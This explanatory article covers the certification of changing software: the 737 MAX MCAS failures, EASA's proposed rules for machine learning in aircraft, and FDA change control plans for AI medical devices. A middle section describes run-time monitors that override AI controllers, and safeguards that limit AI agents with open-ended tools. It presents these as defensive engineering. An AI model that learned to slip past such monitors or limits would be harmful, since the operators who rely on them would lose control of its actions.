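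MCAS read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare it with the other. US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so this design was acceptable only if a false activation would be less than catastrophic. Boeing classed the condition as "hazardous", for which the limit is 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, it multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000 to account for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. With that factor, the system met the limit if it failed less than once in 10,000 hours. The review team considered this a misuse of a figure meant for choosing flight tests.

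The classification depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows pilots one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it a little over 1 degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a crew could easily correct. Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim after every activation, so repeated activations would be no worse than a single one.

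The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the assumption that pilots respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In FAA experiments, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to deal with a malfunction, and a NASA study found that airline pilots also needed much longer than the guidance allowed. Test pilots know which fault is coming and have the right response ready, whereas an airline crew has to work out what is wrong while other alarms sound. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets off several alarms, and Boeing did not run a full workload test of that situation with MCAS included.

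### What the FAA knew

Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the review team concluded that the agency's engineers would not have learned its key details from the certification documents, such as which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. The description was scattered across revisions of older 737 documents, and the certification plans omitted the extension to low speed. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that sets training requirements for new models was not fully aware of the function.

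Much of the review took place inside Boeing. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people at the manufacturer, who act on its behalf. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. The team saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

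### The two accidents

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, describes two flights of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The following day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board.

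The FAA responded on November 7 with an emergency directive that set out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Under this procedure, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand, which is harder when the aircraft is flying faster or the stabiliser has moved further. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed soon after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

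Critics also blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. The House staff acknowledge problems with maintenance records, but both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air aircraft survived its first encounter with MCAS partly because an extra pilot was on board, which no safety assessment could count on.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that Boeing made wrong assumptions about the environment in which MCAS would work. In both accidents, the software received a false angle-of-attack reading and did what its requirements specified, but the pilots did not respond as Boeing had expected. Freezing the software would therefore not have prevented the accidents, and the software would have passed more tests against the same requirements. If a maker of adaptive software relies on users to catch mistakes, it should have to support that assumption with trials on ordinary users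 who don't expect a fault. It would also need to repeat the trials when the software changes, because people who have learned to handle one version may respond badly to the next.

Another explanation is that Boeing changed the product without fully reassessing it. This explanation has the most direct evidence, since the documents show an assessment of revision C and a certificate for revision E. The change was also small by the usual measures, because FAA guidance on which changes are "substantial" enough to need a new type certificate concentrated on large structural alterations and did not count software. The review left out the angle-of-attack sensors altogether because Boeing had not altered them and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers also assess the areas *affecting* a change.

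A regulator could narrow the gap between the assessed version of adaptive software and the version in use by allowing only versions named in the safety assessment to run. It would also need to judge a change by what the new version can do, since an edit to a table can matter more than a new engine part. Even so, a fresh assessment of MCAS might have repeated the four-second assumption and reached the same conclusion.

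The last explanation is delegation. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. This judgement is counterfactual, and the FAA's engineers would first have needed a clear description of the function. The team accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, provided that the regulator supervises it well. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher, describing "grossly insufficient oversight" by an agency too close to the company.

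Frequent updates would make delegation hard to avoid. An office with two technical staff per programme might follow one certification over five years, but it could not examine a new version every week. It would have to choose which decisions to keep, and the manufacturer would have to tell it whenever a function gained more authority. With MCAS, the FAA delegated the decision before it understood how much the function's authority had grown.

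The three explanations are compatible. The wrong assumption about pilots made a single sensor seem acceptable, the outdated assessment left that assumption unchallenged at low speed, and delegation removed an independent reader who might have questioned both. This could have happened without anyone breaking the certification rules. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules then in force when they treated the MAX as a derivative, although it questioned compliance on several other points.

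### The reform of 2020 and after

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check an airliner safety assessment's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related findings. The act also gave the agency more control over which company employees may act for it, and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees' work.

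Some of the follow-up took years. In April 2024 the FAA issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. That August it revised its rule on system safety assessments, drawing on recommendations an advisory group had made in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up that revision. In testimony to the House committee, the FAA noted that Congress had extended several provisions of the 2020 act in 2024 and added yearly training for the manufacturers' delegated staff. The agency said it was still closely supervising Boeing's manufacturing. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) listed the FAA's progress on mandated changes among matters Congress might examine.

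By August 2026 Congress was considering a bill with a different emphasis, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill has support from both parties and would speed up type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft. It would also provide for "clearer delegation of routine tasks", according to BlueSky News' *NBAA praises legislation strengthening aviation certification to boost*. Delegating routine work would free FAA engineers for unusual designs, but someone has to decide what is routine, and Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new or novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

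## Machine learning in aircraft under Europe's proposed rules

An engineer could in principle trace each line of MCAS back to a written requirement, even where the requirement was wrong. A neural network's parameters cannot be traced this way, because a training program sets them by working through examples and nobody writes a requirement for any individual parameter. According to Luettig and colleagues, commercial aircraft contained no AI components as of 2024, not even in their entertainment systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules that would allow some.

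### Why tracing fails for a neural network

A neural network could read the distance, bearing and heading of a nearby aircraft and pick one of five pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn. With three hidden layers of 100 units each, it would have 21,105 parameters. The program that runs such a network is short. It multiplies inputs by parameters, adds the results, sets negative sums to zero and does the same for the next layer. A programmer can trace those lines to a requirement, and a handful of inputs will run every statement and produce both outcomes of every decision. The program would therefore meet DO-178C's coverage targets. It would also meet them if someone replaced all the parameters with random numbers, which would make the network's advice worthless.

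*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an EASA research report, which found that in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper adds that tracing this link relies on a program giving the same output for the same input, and that neural networks break this assumption. The claim about neural networks is too strong, because a locked network of this kind gives the same advice for the same input. The difficulty is that no one can work out the right parameters from a requirement to avoid collisions.

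Existing standards still work for some less critical uses of machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites research that made machine learning compatible with these standards up to level C, for example in software that reads runway signs. Software at the more critical levels, A and B, needs a new approach.

### What the proposal covers

EASA has developed its approach in a series of non-binding concept papers. The second issue, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA sorts AI into levels by how much authority a person hands over to it. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest concept paper, explains the sub-levels.

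| Level | Role of the AI | In the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No |
| 1A, 1B | Helps a person to perceive (1A) or to decide (1B) | Yes |
| 2A, 2B | Decides and acts under human oversight, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Yes |
| 3A | Has full authority, with a person at a distance who can step in | No |
| 3B | Has full authority, with no person involved | No |

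In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications written in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal's scope is limited by level of authority, and 120mAGL's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, lists other exclusions: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn online, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. AI tools that verify other work are also excluded unless a person checks them independently.

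The exclusion of catastrophic failures is only as reliable as the safety assessment that classifies them. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, one grade below catastrophic, so an exclusion worded this way would not by itself have covered it.

The 2025 proposal is a generic framework. A second proposal should connect it to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026) did not include it in the list of recent work it prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, but did include a third issue of the concept paper, released in June. That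 issue explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. EASA took comments on it until August 12.

In the meantime, manufacturers can seek approval one project at a time. EASA has applied its concept papers through "special conditions", extra requirements for a design that the ordinary rules don't cover. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has drafted a special condition based on EASA's framework, and its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* states that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for such systems.

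The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first version focuses on less critical functions and on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As of June 2026, the standard was still in development, with a target date of December.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces tracing with "learning assurance", which moves much of the proof from the code to the data and the training process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. One of EASA's test cases, developed with the company Daedalean, was a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. A similar system illustrates what each step involves.

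The developer first declares the operational design domain. For the runway camera, this might include the range of distances and approach angles, runway types, lighting and weather. According to mefby, EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. Although an engineer can't tell which requirement produced an output, she can check whether the system was operating within the declared domain.

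Next, the developer has to show where the images came from, that the labels are correct and that the images represent the declared conditions. The test images must be independent of the training images, because otherwise a network could score well by memorising particular runways.

EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole domain, but doesn't specify how complete that coverage must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing each condition into ranges and requiring at least one test in every combination. Ten conditions with ten ranges each would give ten billion combinations, so they first remove those that are physically impossible or harmless. In a collision-avoidance example, they could ignore aircraft that were far apart in height with only seconds to go, and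 such cuts reduced the test space by about 60%. They acknowledge that coverage is necessary but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour; one success in a range is weak evidence of how often the system fails there.

After training, the developer verifies the model. *Generalisation* means that it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. EASA asks for a numerical bound on the difference, but accepts that theoretical bounds are usually too loose for large networks. Independent tests give a tighter bound, but it is still loose. If the runway network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, the zero-failure rule puts its error rate below 0.03%. At ten images a second, the network could still misread about 11 images an hour, so the rest of the system must tolerate these errors.

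*Robustness* means that small disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, don't cause large changes in the output. Testers can check this by adding such disturbances. For small networks, they can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Christensen and colleagues describe an early tool, Reluplex, that proved ten properties of collision-avoidance networks, but its running time grows exponentially with network size.

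Engineers then convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can alter its outputs. They combine it with the rest of the system and test the complete system against the original requirements. Once the system is in service, the operator monitors its performance and looks for drift, such as new runway lighting that was absent from the training images.

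EASA leaves much of the method to the developer. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Pilots have a more basic objection. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety functions and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. That would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3. In its conference paper, EASA partly agrees, warning that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic. Authorities could usefully have asked this about Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

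### A collision-avoidance table with every entry checked

Collision avoidance is a much easier case than the runway camera, because the correct answers exist before anyone trains a network. ACAS X, designed to replace the system that now warns pilots of nearby aircraft, looks up its advice in a table. As originally calculated, the table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a reduced version needs at least 4. Recent flight management computers have about half a gigabyte of memory, so researchers have trained networks to reproduce the table.

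Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on two simplified open-source versions. The horizontal system advises turns and uses 40 networks of the kind described above, each covering 53,792 combinations of distance, bearing and heading. The vertical system advises climbs and descents. It uses nine networks, each covering just over four million combinations.

They trained the networks on every combination, then compared each network's advice with the table at every point. The horizontal networks matched it at 99.65% of points and the vertical ones at 97.77%. The researchers then listed the points the networks got wrong, roughly 7,500 for the horizontal system and 800,000 for the vertical one, and stored the correct advice for each. In use, the software first checks whether the current situation is on this list. If it is, the software gives the stored advice, and if not, it runs the network.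 The combination, which they call a Safety Net, agrees with the original table at every point, and a less accurate network would lengthen the list without changing the advice.

Such a complete proof is rare for a neural network, and it is possible here because the inputs are few and bounded. The network needs no separate test data because it never receives an input outside its training set. But the proof covers only the points on the grid, and the software rounds each real situation to the nearest one. The grid has 41 values for the bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the bearing the software uses could be off by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier study of the same technique proved agreement across whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

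The claimed memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the two systems, which take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, with the 4 gigabytes of the real ACAS X, but the simplified problems are far smaller. One byte of advice for each grid point, stored in order, would take about 2 and 35 megabytes, less than the networks and their lists of errors. Networks may save memory at full scale, where the researchers estimate up to 1.2 billion points for each part of the horizontal system, but this experiment doesn't show it.

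The check also cannot show whether the table gives good advice, whether the sensors have located the other aircraft correctly or whether the pilot will respond. No such table exists for the runway camera. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has more possible values than anyone could list, and nobody has written down the right answer for each.

### Learning in flight

The list of known errors is valid only for the exact network that produced it, so each new version needs a new sweep. If the network kept learning in flight, it could start making mistakes at points it used to get right, and the list would not contain them.

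EASA avoids this problem by prohibiting such learning. It told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Training takes place on the ground, and new versions enter service through a controlled and documented change process. Monitoring can reveal that a model needs retraining, but the aircraft can't retrain it. In effect, EASA would approve a series of locked versions. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), likewise recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training.

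The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls locked systems "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI. The agency can assess each version of a learned system much as it would another design change. A learning system would need continuous assurance while in use. According to Luettig and colleagues, the FAA prefers to gain experience on individual projects before writing detailed guidance.

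Engineers have been trying to make aircraft adapt in flight since the 1950s, and their experience gives regulators reason for caution. One of NASA's X-15 rocket planes had a controller that raised its gain (how strongly it moved the controls to correct an error) until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered it. In November 1967 the plane went into a spin at high altitude after an electrical disturbance. It came out of the spin but then began to pitch up and down, and the controller failed to reduce its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The accident had several causes, but the adaptive controller made recovery harder.

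NASA later flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight, and tested it with a simulated jammed tail surface. The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but the pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. An adaptive controller and a pilot can be unstable together even if each is stable alone, because both are correcting the same error.

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA wrote that certification still required ways to show that learning would stay stable and settle quickly enough, and measures of how well a controller performed in abnormal conditions. Ordinary flight controls also adjust to speed and altitude, but they don't learn, because they take their settings from a schedule that engineers fix and test beforehand.

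### Guarding a system that nobody can fully verify

Run-time assurance is a way to use a complex controller without proving that it is correct. A simpler, verified component monitors the controller during operation and takes over when the controller nears a set limit. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM International has published a standard for using the method in aircraft.

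In this design, a state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller could take over immediately and keep the aircraft safe from then on. At each check, a monitor works out every state the aircraft could reach before the fallback could next take over. The complex controller stays in charge if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the monitor switches to the fallback.

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. Its top speed is 20 metres per second and it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take up to half a second to respond, the drone may cover another 10 metres. The drone's measured position may also be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the monitor should apply the brakes 65 metres from the boundary. The drone will then stay inside the boundary no matter what its neural network commands, even if the network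 is still learning.

The developer has to prove that the drone starts in a recoverable state, that the fallback works from every recoverable state and that the monitor never overlooks a state the drone could reach. The developer can then show that if the drone is recoverable at one check, it will be recoverable at the next. This proof does not depend on the network, so the developer can reserve the most demanding certification work for the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

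The proof depends on the drone's physics. If a customer attaches a heavy camera and the drone can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop and can overshoot the boundary by 30 metres. The monitor also needs reliable sensors. One that relied on the same faulty angle-of-attack sensor as MCAS would have received readings of a dangerously high nose and would not have intervened. The proof covers only the hazard the developer chose, so a drone that stays inside its boundary may still hit another drone.

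The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014, in which a human pilot takes the role of the complex controller. The software continuously predicts whether an automatic climb would still clear the ground. If the margin becomes too small, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The system has saved pilots who lost consciousness or became disoriented. The method suits this hazard because a digital map shows where the ground is and a climb is nearly always a safe response.

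Errors by the runway camera's network are harder to catch. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away safely and try again, but the monitor must first recognise that the network has picked out the wrong strip of tarmac. If the monitor could locate the runway independently, the aircraft might not need the network. A weaker check can still help, for example by rejecting a runway position that jumps sideways between two images, but it would miss the error if the network followed a taxiway smoothly all the way down.

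EASA's latest concept paper contains a similar idea for Level 3. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system would replace the human who oversees the AI. To provide the same kind of guarantee, that system would need both a way to detect problems and a safe way to respond.

### When there is no safe state to return to

An agent that acts through open-ended tools may have neither. Stopping, the natural fallback, is not always safe. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, stopping halfway may leave customers missing from both. Stopping also can't bring back a confidential email the agent has already sent. A better fallback would undo earlier actions, but many outside services have no way to do that.

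Another reason danger is hard to recognise in time is that the effects of an agent's actions are hard to predict. The drone's monitor can use the laws of motion to calculate where the drone could be in half a second. No comparable law predicts what a supplier will do after receiving an email, or which other programs will run after the agent edits a shared file. The harm may also appear weeks after the action, far too late for a fallback.

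Developers can give agents some safeguards that resemble the drone's boundary. A payment service can refuse to let an agent spend more than $500 a day, and it can prove that the limit holds by adding up the payments, whatever model the agent uses. An agent can also work on a copy of the database, so that discarding the copy is a safe fallback. But the payment limit doesn't prevent the agent from spending $500 on the wrong thing, and it covers only payments through that service. If the customer connects a second account, the agent can reach states that the original proof left out, so someone has to redo the analysis before the agent uses that account.

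## Medical software that changes after clearance

Redoing an analysis after every change is slow and expensive, so American regulators have looked for ways to do part of it in advance. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a list of planned changes with the device. If the FDA authorises the list, the maker can make those changes without seeking authorisation again. However, most medical software reaches the market on much less evidence than a drug does, and the later changes build on that evidence.

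### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) gives the tongue depressor as an example of Class I. Devices that sustain life belong in Class III, and many AI devices are in Class II. Devices that need review take one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, with a similar device already on sale | That the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
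| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | That the device is safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for the new type |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, with robust clinical evidence |

On the 510(k) route, the maker compares its device with an earlier one, called the *predicate*. The two devices must have the same intended use, meaning the purpose and users the maker declares. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, which it can often do without a clinical trial.

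*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that 96% of more than 1,200 AI devices came to market this way. The total had reached about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The share is high partly because predicates accumulate. The first product of its kind needs a De Novo decision, which creates a new device type, and later products of that type can cite an earlier one as a predicate.

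Kim thinks the FDA is making a category error. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 for physical objects, and he argues that equivalence makes no sense for models whose behaviour comes from statistical training. Two programs can have the same purpose and read the same scans, yet fail on different patients. But Kim overstates the problem with AI devices when he describes 510(k) as a route designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, since many makers submit test results. For example, the maker of MammoScreen 4, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, compared it with an earlier version. The software company Innolitics lists the new version's AUC as 0.894. AUC is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen case with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

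A comparison like this doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use the program. It can also allow sensitivity to decline gradually from one device to the next. If every device is allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth device after the first could be 10 points less sensitive than the first.

### When a change needs a new review

After 510(k) clearance, a maker needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker first judges whether a change needs a submission, and it only has to document the smaller ones. Retraining a diagnostic model would often need one because it can alter the answer for any patient, while rewording a menu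 rarely would.

A company that retrained its model every three months might therefore need four submissions a year. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid these repeated submissions, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA authorises it together with the device. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts that the FDA set out in its December 2024 version.

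*Description of modifications.* The maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It names three kinds that may qualify:

- better performance after retraining on new data of the same type;
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner; and
- use in a particular group of patients within the population the device already covers, once there is enough data on them.

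Every change must stay within the device's intended use. It should normally not alter the indications for use, which are the specific conditions, patients and settings on the label.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it for each change. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals. The maker has to test the whole device, because a model that gains sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) may lose specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The maker also compares each new version with the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against the slow decline that a chain of predicates permits. Similarly, a competitor that cites the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the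 FDA reviewed, without any later changes made under the plan.

In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. For example, one update might make a model more sensitive to faint shadows, and another might let it accept images from a noisier scanner. Either could be harmless alone, but together they could cause many false alarms.

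If the FDA and the maker can't agree on the plan, the agency can still authorise the device without it.

### Automatic and local changes

The plan must state whether a person or the software will implement each change. The FDA's guidance covers continuous learning, which EASA prohibits in certified aircraft, but the FDA promises only to consider such plans. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and recommends that they discuss the idea with reviewers before submitting anything. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that case-by-case advice could be inconsistent across companies. Automatic updates are also difficult in practice because they need a steady supply of new cases with reliable answers to test against. In radiology, for example, the reliable answer may come from a biopsy weeks later.

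A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The maker must state which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling must describe each site's version. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder, and releases the update only at the sites where it applies.

Local versions may suit each hospital's patients better, but they are much harder to test. If a convincing test takes 400 patients with the disease, testing separate versions for 50 hospitals takes 20,000. A small hospital might take years to see 400 such patients.

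### A new X-ray machine

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that radiologists read those images first. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model and add support for new X-ray machines. Suppose the original device catches 90% of misplaced tubes, and the maker now wants to support machines from another manufacturer.

1. The maker collects images from the new machines. It sets aside a test set with 400 misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied no training data, and radiologists settle the right answer for each image by a method the plan specifies.
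2. Its engineers retrain the model without access to the test set.
3. They test the new version. On the new machines, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 85%. On the old machines, sensitivity may be at most 3 points below the original's. The plan has similar limits for specificity.
4. If the model passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and releases the new version.

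If the model catches 360 of the 400 misplaced tubes, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The lower end of the interval is about 87%, so the model passes. If it catches 350, its measured sensitivity is 87.5%, but the lower end is about 84%, so it fails. With only 100 misplaced tubes in the test set, a model with a measured sensitivity of 90% would also fail, because the margin would be about 6 points. The rule therefore gives the maker a reason to collect enough images.

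After a failure, the maker must record the result and not release the change. The existing version stays on sale for the old machines. The maker can't simply lower the limit to 84%, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) identifies an exception: only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change. The maker may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, one hospital exported its images at the wrong resolution. But the maker investigates the failure itself, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

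If the retrained model also turned out to recognise a collapsed lung, the FDA concludes that the maker would need a new submission because the plan did not mention that task, even if the model were just as accurate at it. The maker would also need a new submission if it replaced the planned method of determining the correct answers with another.

The FDA doesn't see the test results before the release. If the maker later submits the device for some other reason, it has to summarise the changes, but the agency doesn't intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. The system relies on penalties to keep makers to the plan. A departure generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and if the FDA finds out, it can seek a seizure or an injunction.

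### An update to a lung-disease program

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from some 200 other diseases. The FDA authorised version 1, which uses only the scan, through the De Novo route in 2024. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

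The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and evidence that neither had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

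Version 2 passed easily. It detected three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. These differences could be due to chance, so the test was only weak evidence that the update helped, though it was good evidence that the update did no great harm.

The company had validated version 1 on the same 300 patients. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, because both versions are tested on the same scans. But it gives no new information about other hospitals, and a test set becomes less trustworthy every time a developer learns from its results. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will prevent this. If the software had passed the same test three more times by version 5, the company would need to test it on new patients before anyone relied on its score.

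### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026) reports the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first device with a plan was authorised in the third quarter of 2023. For 72% of the plans, the public summary covered all four items the study checked: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. The other summaries left out at least one item, so a hospital could not learn from them everything the FDA recommends makers disclose.

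Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say its causes are unknown. Some of this is due to timing, since the FDA finalised its advice nearly two years into the period. Ropes & Gray point to the work involved and doubt whether changes will always arrive sooner. A maker has to design the tests for an update it may never release. Some makers may also not want to change a product that sells.

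Plans are nonetheless becoming part of the ordinary rules. In June 2026, the FDA published an order classifying a type of imaging software that is defined partly by having a plan (FDA, 2026). The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires labelling for such software to include a summary of the software's current performance and a description of situations in which it may fail.

### The same model at another hospital

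A change control plan governs what the maker does to its software. But a model can perform worse even if nobody changes it, because the hospital using it has different patients, equipment or habits.

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with an electronic records system used at hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The model's record is evidence about moving a model between hospitals, but not about the quality of FDA reviews, because hospitals used it without FDA clearance.

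*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis by combining public-health surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. By that standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

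The AUC was 0.63. The results below are for an alert set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of those it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have made a difference for about one in every 38 patients the model flagged.

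A lower rate of sepsis in Michigan might explain why so many alerts were false, but it doesn't explain the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The definition of sepsis probably explains some of the gap. Epic's label relied partly on billing codes and on what doctors did, so the model may have learned to spot patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The study covered one health system and could not separate this effect from differences in patients or record-keeping. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, according to the health news site STAT.

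A model that needs local tuning also needs a local test at each new health system, even if it has performed well at three others.

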